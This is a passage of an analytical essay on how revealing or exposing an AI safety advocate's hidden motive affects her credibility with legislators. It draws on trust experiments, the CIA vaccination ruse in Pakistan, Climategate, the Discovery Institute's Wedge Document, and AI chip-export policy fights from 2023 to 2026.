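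A promise restored trust quickly if the partner had not lied, but by the sixth round it made little difference because the partner's behaviour had already shown that they could be trusted. After deception, a promise achieved little even at first. The apology had no clear effect in either case. At the end, participants rated their partner's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.5 among those who had received no notes and 2.2 among those whom the partner had deceived, or 2.6 if they had also received an apology and a promise, although everyone had seen the same five fair rounds.

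Partners who sent false notes earned more at first, averaging $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for those who didn't. Over the next four rounds they averaged $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Relative to the other partners, they gained about $7 in the first two rounds and lost about $10 in the next four.

The experiment probably makes the analyst's prospects look worse than they are in one respect. The partner broke an explicit promise and cost people money, while the analyst's figures were accurate and the aide lost nothing by using them. Schweitzer and colleagues measured how much deception adds to the harm of bad treatment, not the effect of deception alone. But the experiment also makes her prospects look better in another respect, because participants saw every fair decision their partner made, even when they had refused to take part. An aide who stops meeting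 the analyst won't see how careful her next report is.

A different apology might have worked better. This one was only for taking too much money, with no mention of the false notes, no explanation and no offer of anything in return. Schweitzer and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and others, in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation that she had filed an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but less when it was of dishonesty. The analyst can't plausibly deny her motive when a memo in her own words is on the front page, but she can deny having misled anyone about smuggling and prove it by showing her sources.

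Apologising also makes any repetition worse. Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, found that people who expressed guilt and then repeated the behaviour seemed more hypocritical than people who had expressed shame, because observers take guilt as a sign that someone will change. If the analyst tells the aide she feels guilty about not mentioning superintelligence, she risks seeming more hypocritical if she leaves it out of her next briefing on chips.

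### Early, late or never

No experiment has compared advocates who state their motive at the start, advocates whom a newspaper exposes, and advocates whose motive never comes out. Three of the studies, all using seven-point scales, allow a rough comparison. The front-group experiment gives ratings for a hidden motive and an exposed one. Hicks and Lobato found that stating a value lowered ratings by 0.12 points, and by 0.52 in their analysis of the earlier data. If a candid advocate receives the same rating as an unexposed front group, minus that reduction, the outcomes are as follows.

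| What happens to the motive | Change in the advocate's credibility |
|---|---|
| It never comes out | +0.37 |
| She states it at the start, at the lower cost | +0.25 |
| She states it at the start, at the higher cost | −0.15 |
| Somebody exposes it later | −0.60 |

Silence is the best choice if the secret is safe. With the smaller loss from candour, candour is the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds about 12%. With the larger loss, that threshold is about 54%. Exposure may hurt the analyst less than it hurt the front groups, which were working against what their readers wanted. If it did half as much damage, the lower threshold would rise to about 25%, and with the larger loss from candour she would do better to stay silent even if exposure were certain.

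These thresholds come from students and online volunteers, and the study that found the smaller loss of credibility deserves more trust than the other. The thresholds suggest that advocates should be most open with the people most likely to find out. If a congressional office checks its visitors' backgrounds and sees them every year, the chance that it discovers a motive could easily exceed 12% or even 25%. A radio audience probably won't discover it, and an advocate would find it harder to explain extinction risk to them in the time she has.

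The calculation includes only the analyst's own credibility. She benefits as long as her motive stays secret, but if it comes out, the aide may also stop trusting a colleague who has always been open about extinction. An AI safety movement that cares about both of them should therefore accept less risk of exposure than the analyst would for herself.

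## Movements and programmes before and after an exposure

Laboratory studies of exposure last a few weeks at most, and their participants have little at stake. Historical exposures can be followed for years, but usually nobody can say what would have happened without them. Three cases are unusually well documented: a CIA operation in Pakistan, a theft of climate scientists' emails, and a leaked plan to promote an alternative to evolution. In the first two, trust fell most among people already inclined to distrust the exposed group. Where researchers tracked public attention, it faded quickly, but organised opponents kept using the stories for years.

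### A vaccination drive with a second purpose

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and it wanted proof before sending troops into an allied country. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the hope of collecting DNA from children in the compound. Afridi hired health workers who knew nothing of the plan. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011, then moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July.

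The health workers did vaccinate children, apparently with safe vaccine. Like the analyst's briefing, the drive had an honest public purpose and a hidden one. However, learning that a foreign spy agency used a children's vaccination drive as cover is far worse than learning that a lobbyist had a second reason for wanting a bill.

The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a vaccinator who had worked for the CIA. They stepped up their campaign, and a religious edict of June 2012 warned that polio workers might be spies too, naming Afridi.

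*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimates how much these events reduced vaccination. It combines two comparisons, because simply comparing rates before and after July 2011 would have mixed the effect of the ruse with everything else that changed in Pakistan that year.

One comparison was between children born at different times. Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore mostly decided whether to vaccinate before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 had to decide afterwards. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann left out the children born in between. For the measles vaccine, which children receive later, they moved the dates accordingly.

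The study also compared districts by their sympathy for the Taliban, measured as the share of the 2008 vote that went to a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the group. The coalition won 3% nationally but more than 20% in some districts. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's messages and to believe them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that vaccination falls from 50% among older children to 40% among younger ones in a district with strong Islamist support, and from 60% to 58% in a district with little. Whatever caused the two-point fall in the second district may also have affected the first. The remaining eight points of the first district's fall are the estimated effect of the ruse and the propaganda that followed. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

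The actual calculation for polio used 16,788 children in 110 districts. It also adjusted for lasting differences between districts, for anything that affected all children born in the same month, and for each child's age at the interview. A vaccination counted only if the interviewer could see it on the child's card. The table shows the estimated change for each one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support. The figures for girls are the sum of two of the study's estimates.

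| First dose | Children who had it | Change, all children | Change, boys | Change, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | −5.8 points | −4.5 | −7.3 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45% | −5.4 points | −3.9 | −7.0 |
| Measles | 28% | −5.4 points | −4.2 | −6.6 |

These falls are 12% to 20% of the average vaccination rates. Between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support, the relative fall was 23% to 39%.

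In districts with little Islamist support, children's vaccination rates at each age looked much the same before and after the news, so the harm seems to have been concentrated where people already sympathised with the Taliban. The method can't rule out a smaller fall across the whole country, because it measures only how much further rates fell in some districts than in others.

The difference between girls and boys was statistically clear for polio and the combined vaccine, but not for measles. Nothing in *The Guardian*'s story gave parents a reason to protect daughters more than sons, but according to one rumour, the vaccine was meant to sterilise Muslim girls in particular. The ruse did not support that rumour, since it showed only that a vaccinator could be a spy, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think it probably made the Taliban's other claims more believable too.

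The analyst's memo could have the same effect on AI safety groups. It shows that one advocate had an unstated reason for wanting chips tracked. A chip company that had been calling the bill a doomsday cult's project could cite the memo as proof, although the memo contains nothing about a cult.

### What else could explain the fall

The evidence gives little support to three other possible causes of the fall. The older children's records showed no sign that vaccination was already declining in strongly Islamist districts. Nor is there evidence that vaccinators stopped visiting those districts. Government records showed no difference in how often polio campaigns took place, and allowing for the number of campaigns hardly changed the estimates. The killing of vaccination workers is also an unlikely cause, because it began in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the study were born, and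 the region with the worst violence was not in the sample.

Parents might also have been afraid of the Taliban without believing them. If so, vaccination should have fallen most where the Taliban fought most. When Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann considered fighting and Islamist support together, only Islamist support clearly predicted the fall.

The effect of the news is harder to separate from the effect of the propaganda. Vaccination fell further where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources than where they followed Pakistan's mainstream media, which covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the Taliban's use of the story mattered more than the story itself. But the data on news habits come from a 2013 survey, and the scandal may have changed whom people trusted by then.

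On that evidence, the size of the loss depends partly on whether someone can use the exposure. An embarrassing memo might do little harm if nobody repeats it. The analyst has opponents with large lobbying budgets, and they would have good reason to repeat her memo.

### The people who paid for it

The losses in Pakistan fell on people who had no part in the ruse. Parents in districts with strong Islamist support became less likely to take a sick child to a formal medical worker and more likely to see a spiritualist, a homeopath or another informal healer. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support raised the use of traditional birth attendants by 3.8 percentage points and added about 0.8 polio cases per district in a year, nearly double the average. The annual polio data included some months from before the disclosure.

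This is the best available measurement of spillover from an exposed motive. Distrust spread from one doctor to other health workers and then, apparently, to medicine itself. The theoretical models predict this kind of spillover. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann add that vaccines are especially vulnerable because parents can't easily learn from experience whether a vaccine works, since a child who never catches polio might not have caught it without the vaccine either.

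Warnings about extinction have the same weakness, because an aide can't check them the way he can check a smuggling figure. The memo is therefore likely to do more harm to a later case for a treaty than to the case for tracking chips, even if someone else argues for the treaty.

Violence against vaccinators also rose. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, counted 362 violent incidents linked to polio vaccination in 14 countries between 1998 and 2024, with 359 deaths. Pakistan accounted for 69% of all deaths and injuries, and the numbers there increased substantially after the ruse. Worldwide, the numbers peaked in 2014. There is no comparison group, and the Taliban were also at war with Pakistan's government, so these counts can't show how many attacks the ruse caused.

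In January 2013, the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest against the use of vaccination as cover for spying. The White House replied in May 2014 with a pledge to end the practice, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs*. The CIA had adopted a policy in August 2013 of making no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers. In a 2014 email exchange that the CIA later released, a spokesperson explained that publicising the policy was meant to remove an excuse for attacks on vaccinators. The pledge came almost three years after the exposure, and nobody has shown that it changed any parent's mind.

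Vaccination partly recovered. The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012 than for those born in the year after the disclosure. Around that time, vaccinators began bringing in local religious leaders and carrying books and videos that explained why vaccines were compatible with Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this may have helped but didn't test whether it did.

The recovery may not have held everywhere. Badizadegan and Thompson cite a survey in which more parents in two Pakistani districts reported ever refusing polio drops in 2020 than in 2012. A 2025 review, *A critical overview of the recent resurgence of polio in Pakistan*, cites a UNICEF survey in which up to 23% of parents in high-risk districts had refused at least once. The review lists many other obstacles, including poverty, weak government and difficult terrain, and the ruse can't be blamed for all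 of the refusals.

### Emails from climate scientists

In November 2009, someone stole emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. People who doubted global warming said they showed scientists manipulating their results, and the affair became known as "Climategate". Inquiries later cleared the scientists of misconduct. Climategate was mostly an accusation, although it looked like an exposure because the private emails were real.

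Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared a 2008 national survey of Americans with one they carried out in December 2009 and January 2010, within weeks of the stolen emails' release. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly, and they concluded that the emails were partly responsible.

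Trust in scientists fell mainly among political conservatives and people with a strongly individualistic outlook. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming.

Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered whether the poor economy, a new president and Congress, shrinking media coverage and an abnormal winter had contributed to the change in opinion between the surveys. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Pakistan because news of the emails could reach the whole country, so there was no comparison group of similar people who had barely been exposed to it. The later survey also came too soon to show whether the loss lasted.

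Internet searches give some evidence of how long people paid attention. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes a study by Anderegg and Goldsmith, who tracked searches for "climategate" in the last two months of 2009. The number of searches halved every six days, a rate that would leave about 3% of the original number after a month. Searches about climate change in general had been declining since 2007, well before the theft.

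The search data cannot support the conclusion, in the University of Oxford's account of the study, that there was no long-term change in scepticism. As Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out, someone who looks up an alleged hoax may want proof of wrongdoing or may just want to know what happened. Anderegg and Goldsmith themselves wrote that their data gave no insight into changes of opinion. People can also stop searching because they have already made up their minds.

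Polling better supports the view that little changed. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports no meaningful change in public trust in scientists who study the environment, despite efforts to use the emails against them. This is compatible with a real loss among conservatives, since a drop within one group can be hard to see in a national average. The two research teams may also have asked different questions.

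Opponents kept using the story after the public had lost interest. According to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), the same study found that interest in the emails on climate-sceptic blogs was still growing years later.

Climate scientists had two advantages that the analyst lacks. Thousands of researchers who had never written to anyone at East Anglia had reached the same conclusions, and the inquiries could establish that the accused had done nothing wrong. An inquiry into the analyst could at best confirm that her smuggling figures were right. It could not clear her of having the motive in her memo, because she does have it.

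### The Wedge document

Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause, rather than unguided evolution, best explains some features of living things. Its main promoter, a Seattle think tank called the Discovery Institute, presented it as a scientific theory. In 1999 an internal plan from the institute appeared online. According to Internet Infidels, a website critical of religion, an anonymous person had obtained it that March.

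The plan became known as the "Wedge Document". It compared the dominant materialist view of science to a giant tree that a small wedge could split, with criticism of Darwin as the thin edge. Its governing goals were to defeat scientific materialism and replace it with the understanding that God created nature and human beings. The institute hoped that ten states would include design theory in their science teaching within five years. It wanted design, within twenty years, to be the dominant perspective in science and to permeate religious, moral and political life. The plan listed congressional staff among the people to win over and described Christians as the natural base of popular support.

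This is the historical case closest to the analyst's. The institute made an argument that could appeal to people who didn't share its larger aims, and an internal paper explained how winning that argument would advance those aims. The analyst's memo likewise explains how winning the argument for chip tracking would advance a halt to AI development.

The institute ignored the controversy for some time, then published a reply titled *The "Wedge Document"* and subtitled "So What?" The institute described the plan as an early fundraising proposal and stood by its contents. It denied that anything had been secret, because much of the text had already appeared on its website and in a brochure. It also argued that a theory's religious implications are separate from the evidence for it, writing, "Motives don't matter in science. Evidence does." Its example was the biologist Richard Dawkins, who has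 said that Darwin made it possible to be an intellectually fulfilled atheist, a remark that the institute said nobody thinks disqualifies evolution.

An AI safety advocate could copy this defence almost word for word, and it is largely correct in the theoretical models. It works less well when listeners can't judge the evidence themselves, or when they do and find it poor.

### How a court used it

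In October 2004, the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make biology students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of alternatives including intelligent design. Administrators then read students a statement directing them to *Of Pandas and People*, a textbook on intelligent design. Eleven parents sued. After a six-week trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania struck down the policy in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005).

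Motive mattered legally in this case because the American constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. One test the court applied was whether the policy had a genuine non-religious purpose. The board said it wanted to improve science teaching and encourage critical thinking. Judge John E. Jones III called these stated purposes a sham.

He reached this conclusion largely because the board said it wanted better science lessons but hadn't acted as if it did. It had consulted no scientists or scientific organisations and had ignored its own science teachers. Most of the members who voted for the policy admitted that they didn't know what intelligent design was.

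An aide could apply the same test to the analyst. If her think tank had employed someone who understood the Chinese military, and had followed smuggling cases even when no bill was pending, that record would support her claim to care about security. If it had worked only on measures that would also help to halt AI development, and dropped every other security issue, the aide would have grounds to call the security argument a pretext, and the memo would confirm what her record already suggested.

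The judge described the Wedge Document as dramatic evidence of the movement's religious aims. The Dover board's lawyers asked him to disregard it because the board members had never heard of it. He refused because the document helped to show what intelligent design was, whether or not the board members had read it. Someone could likewise quote a stranger's memo against an AI safety group at a hearing on a bill that the group and the stranger both supported.

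Lying made the board's position worse. The chair of its curriculum committee had raised $850 at his church to buy copies of *Of Pandas and People*. He passed the money to the board president, whose father bought the books. When lawyers questioned the two men under oath in January 2005, both concealed the source of the donation. The judge counted their untruthful testimony as further evidence of an improper purpose. He was much gentler with the movement's leading thinkers, and accepted that many of them had sincere and deeply held beliefs.

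The Wedge Document probably didn't decide the case, and the board could well have lost even if nobody had leaked it. Jones thought the drafts of the textbook were the strongest evidence that intelligent design was a form of creationism. Soon after the Supreme Court banned the teaching of creation science in 1987, the textbook's editors had replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words with "intelligent design" without changing the definition. Jones separately concluded that intelligent design was not science.

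The ruling is also a poor guide to what Congress would do. A law that tracks chips is valid whether its supporters fear China or superintelligence, so no court would strike it down because of the analyst's memo, and exposure could hurt the bill only by changing votes.

### What the public and teachers made of it

Few Americans seem to have noticed the Wedge Document. In August 2005, six years after the leak and weeks before the trial, Gallup found that 17% of Americans were very familiar with the term "intelligent design" and 25% were not at all familiar with it. People who had barely heard of intelligent design were unlikely to have opinions about a strategy paper for promoting it.

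Belief in creation changed slowly, if at all. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans whether God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so (Gallup, 2024).

| Year | Share who believed this |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 44% |
| 1999, months after the leak | 47% |
| 2004 | 45% |
| 2006, months after the ruling | 46% |
| 2012 | 46% |
| 2019 | 40% |
| 2024 | 37% |

Belief in creation did not drop suddenly after either event, and the later decline could easily have come from Americans becoming less religious. The question also doesn't measure trust in the Discovery Institute, so people could have concluded that the institute had misled them without changing their minds about God.

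*Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools* compares surveys from 2007 and 2019 of biology teachers, a more informed audience. In both years, 14% told students that intelligent design was a valid scientific alternative. The share who said they did not do so rose from 32% to 58%, mostly because fewer teachers skipped the question or called it inapplicable. Supporters of the idea apparently kept their view, while teachers who had not taken a position came out against it. But both surveys came after the ruling, so they can't show what the ruling changed, let alone what the leak did.

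The leak had its main effect through a few people who studied the document. According to Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's 'Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005), the document was a basis for a book by Barbara Forrest, a philosophy professor in Louisiana. Forrest then testified as an expert witness in the Dover trial, and the judge relied on her account of the movement's history. The trial took place six years after the leak, when most of the public still knew very little about intelligent design.

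### Who changed their minds, and for how long

American conservatives and Pakistani districts that supported Islamist parties both had political reasons to distrust the exposed group before the news came out, and both reacted more strongly than the rest of the population. This fits the laboratory finding that party loyalty affects how people judge deception. It also fits the simpler explanation that hostile audiences hear about an exposure more often because their own leaders talk about it.

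Losing the trust of people who were already suspicious can still do harm. The ruse put off the parents who were inclined to refuse the polio vaccine, and they were the ones vaccinators most needed to persuade. AI safety advocates who took the security argument to conservatives may face the same problem. If the motive comes out and conservatives react most strongly, the advocates will lose the audience they chose the argument for.

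The Dover judge doesn't fit this pattern. Nothing in his ruling suggests that he came to the case hostile to the board, and he based his decision on evidence that he had weeks to examine. Legislative aides are somewhere between him and the public. Like him, they have a professional reason to ask what an advocate really wants, but nobody requires them to read the documents or hear the other side before they stop answering the advocate's emails.

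How long the damage lasts seems to depend on whether people keep repeating the story after news coverage ends. Climate-sceptic bloggers, the Taliban and opponents of intelligent design all kept an exposure in circulation because it helped them win an argument they were already having. Distrust may last without such repetition when the original wrong was severe. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and on French colonial medical campaigns in Central Africa. Both the study and the campaigns reduced people's use of medicine for generations. An advocate's unstated motive doesn't injure anyone in that way, so the medical cases are probably poor guides to how long distrust of her would last.

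Vaccinators in Pakistan brought in religious leaders whom doubtful parents already trusted, rather than trying to prove their own trustworthiness. Vaccination rates partly recovered, although nobody has established that the religious leaders were the reason. A retired officer who had checked the smuggling figures himself might help the bill in Congress in the same way.

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022 exposed a fraud against its customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had openly supported effective altruism, so the case provides little evidence about how people react to an undisclosed motive. It is an example of spillover, however, because the scandal hurt the reputation of a movement whose other members had mostly never met him.

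FTX also makes later exposures harder to interpret. If the newspaper that prints the analyst's memo mentions that effective altruists fund her think tank, some readers will think of Bankman-Fried before they read what the memo says about chips. If she then lost readers' trust, it would be partly because of the memo and partly because of a crime she had no part in, and researchers couldn't easily separate the two effects with a survey taken the following week.

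## The record in AI policy since 2023

Nobody has published a memo quite like the analyst's, but since 2023 reporters and opponents have repeatedly tied AI safety advocates to effective altruism and its donors. Each episode combined a few documented facts with a much larger accusation, often made by someone with a stake in the outcome. Congressional Republicans still kept supporting limits on chip exports, including bills that opponents blamed on "doomers". No legislator, aide or official seems to have said on the record that they stopped trusting a security argument after learning that its author feared extinction.

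### Fellows, grants and an email

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the donor then called Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for fellowships that put AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit, ran the programme. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow handling AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the government, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity.

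Critics quoted in the article feared that this money was shifting Congress's attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to remote catastrophes. They also thought the resulting rules would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote a White House blueprint on AI and civil rights, said "It's all kind of hidden" and worried that lawmakers wouldn't know about the conflicts of interest.

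Politico mainly revealed funding. The people it named had often stated their concern about extinction in public. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI a month earlier. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had recommended licensing advanced AI to a House committee and in *The Washington Post*.

An email Alstott sent in April 2023 more closely resembles the analyst's memo. In it, he shared a detailed licensing proposal with several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by eBay's billionaire founder. He wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final. The email is evidence of quiet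 lobbying, but not that Alstott gave the staff one reason while acting on another.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it welcomed ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy said many of its AI policy grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe, and denied that it or its grantees were seeking financial gain. RAND said no funder could influence its findings.

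The congressional offices also defended themselves. Spokespeople for two senators said the senators made their own decisions, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. None of the offices that answered criticised a fellow. These replies are weak evidence of continued trust, however, because a press officer would be unlikely to admit that a donor's employee had influenced their boss.

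Politico's story became harsher as it spread. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy in a *Fortune* newsletter as "covertly wielding influence" across Washington, although Politico had taken some of its details from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites.

### A reporter looks up her sources

The closest real counterpart to the aide is a reporter for VentureBeat. In December 2023 she wrote about the danger that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments might steal the *weights* of an advanced AI model, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. Her sources, Anthropic's head of information security and two RAND researchers, all made a security argument.

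The next day she read in Politico that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report how they protected their model weights. She also read that RAND had taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. She looked up her sources and found that RAND's report on weights had five authors, all with strong ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report.

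She told readers that she had partly missed the story, and that the beliefs of people working on AI security mattered to her. But she didn't withdraw the claim that someone might steal the weights. A month later, again in VentureBeat, she asked people outside the movement about that claim. Executives at two rival AI companies said they also kept their weights secret, though for business reasons, and one of them doubted that weights were the key to misuse. Ian Bremmer, who runs a political-risk consultancy, said the debate about securing weights was legitimate and that it would be wrong to assume purely cynical motives.

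The idealised listener in the theoretical models would have responded in much the same way, trusting the original sources less and looking for independent ones. But this is one journalist, and caring about undisclosed ties is part of a journalist's job. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He thought the ties should have surprised nobody, because effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI security.

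### New uses for the same facts

In December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, complained about planned grants for AI safety research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute, had told committee staff that it would fund two outside groups without an open competition. The lawmakers wrote that researchers in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to support their claims. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not gone through academic peer review.

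The letter named no grant recipient. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, who said RAND was one of the groups the letter referred to. They also said congressional members and staff were worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk.

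This is the closest the record comes to showing congressional staff losing trust in an organisation because of its motives, and the evidence is second-hand. One source's employer had its own interest in how Congress regulated AI. The lawmakers' written objections were about secrecy and poor evidence, and would also have applied to a group with no views on extinction. They at least suggest that a sceptical committee asks for an open competition and research that others can check.

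*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024, accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish agenda by presenting AI as a new arms race. This is the accusation that applies most directly to security arguments, because readers could object to the argument itself as well as to whoever was behind it. An advocate who talks about China to win over conservatives may therefore lose people on the left who would have listened to a warning about extinction.

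That September, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, cited the same links when he asked RAND in a letter to explain its part in the executive order and to identify everyone there who had worked on the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed to Politico's reporting, the Open Philanthropy grants and Matheny's seat on Horizon's board. According to Cruz, the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in congressional testimony.

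Cruz used these facts to argue that the Biden administration wanted to control what Americans could say online. Open Philanthropy's grants were for work on AI and biosecurity, which has little to do with censoring social media. The Taliban had similarly used the vaccination ruse to support an accusation they were already making. Cruz also wrote his letter weeks before a presidential election, about an order signed by the other party's president, so it can't show that he had ever trusted RAND's advice on AI. But RAND still had to account for a disclosed funder nearly a year after the first reports, to a senator with the standing to demand documents.

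### The GAIN AI Act and the "doomers"

In 2025 the accusation spread to the debate over chip exports. The GAIN AI Act, introduced by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have made companies fill American orders for advanced AI chips before selling any to China or other countries of concern. Tom's Hardware reported that the act appeared in the Senate's text of the annual defence bill on 2 September.

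A week later Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), and Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass wrote to senators asking them to keep it. They argued that chips were scarce, that sales to China would push American start-ups and universities to the back of the queue, and that the bill addressed serious national security concerns. They didn't mention extinction. Nvidia had denied that there was a shortage, so they quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that everything was sold out. An aide could quickly check that quotation without having to trust the people who sent it.

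Nvidia called the bill's supporters "A.I. doomers" and attacked their motives in the campaign that The New York Times (2025) reported on the day of the letter. The company could make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes Nvidia calling an earlier Biden rule on chip exports "doomer science fiction" and accusing pundits of feeding Congress fake news.

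Some of the people called doomers didn't fit the label. The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* complains that Nvidia was calling even nationalist conservatives such as Cass doomers, when they were "anything but". In Morris's model, someone in Cass's position might drop a true argument to avoid seeming to have a hidden agenda. Cass didn't drop his, and American Compass endorsed the next major chip bill as well.

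One documented fact was relevant to Nvidia's charge. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the bill. During the fellow's time there, Banks's office also worked with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren on letters about Nvidia and China. The office didn't reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said that its fellows' work was entirely up to their hosts, and a person close to it said that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

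The fellow was in the office, but nobody has shown what the fellow did there. Banks had his own reasons to keep chips from China, and publicly defended the measure as "America First". *The New York Times* found that Nvidia's campaign had shocked Republicans who supported the limits. These Republicans knew why they supported the limits, and a company with billions at stake was telling them that their ideas came from left-wing doomsayers.

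The provision passed the Senate, but Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that it was dropped from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Neither the Senate vote nor the provision's removal shows what legislators thought of its supporters, because senators were voting on a whole defence bill and the negotiators who settled the final text didn't have to explain each omission.

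The "doomer" label does not seem to have turned legislators against the measure. In early November, two months into the campaign, a bipartisan group of senators introduced it as a separate bill, according to Brookings. The president's opposition explains the outcome better. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported in September that China hawks were voicing concerns about Trump's technology deals but mostly not challenging him on them. Democrats wanted Huang to testify about chip sales to China, but no Republican would join them.

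Some critics also opposed the measure on its merits. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that it would hurt American chipmakers without making the country safer. A legislator persuaded by that argument could vote against the measure without thinking less of its supporters. In December, Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* described Huang as relieved at reports that lawmakers had removed the measure.

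### A dozen influencers and a 42–2 vote

The next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, came from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It would give Congress 30 days' notice of advanced AI chip exports to adversaries and a chance to review and block them, much as it can with arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

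In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of another powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. Within days, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked Mast's bill in strikingly similar words. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts. Eight mentioned winning or losing the AI race, seven said the bill would strip Trump of power, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L instead of the capital I in "AI". Several called the bill a Democratic scheme, although a Republican had written it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to one such post.

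Model Republic found that several of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays influencers to post. It did not find proof that anyone had paid for these posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection with them. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that publishes Model Republic, says it takes no position on the bill.

The influencers accused the bill's supporters of a hidden partisan motive. One of them, Laura Loomer, wrote that "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staff and Democratic AI executives such as Dario Amodei were behind much of the bill's media support. Amodei had been outspoken, and Khawam quotes him comparing chip exports to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

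The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Mast told Nvidia in a public post that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. Each side had now accused the other of undisclosed motives, and Mast had no proof of payment either.

Mast was also willing to be publicly associated with groups that worry about AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, among the bill's supporters, alongside American Compass and the hawkish FDD Action. If Republicans had come to regard Carson's group as a liability, Mast could easily have left it off the list.

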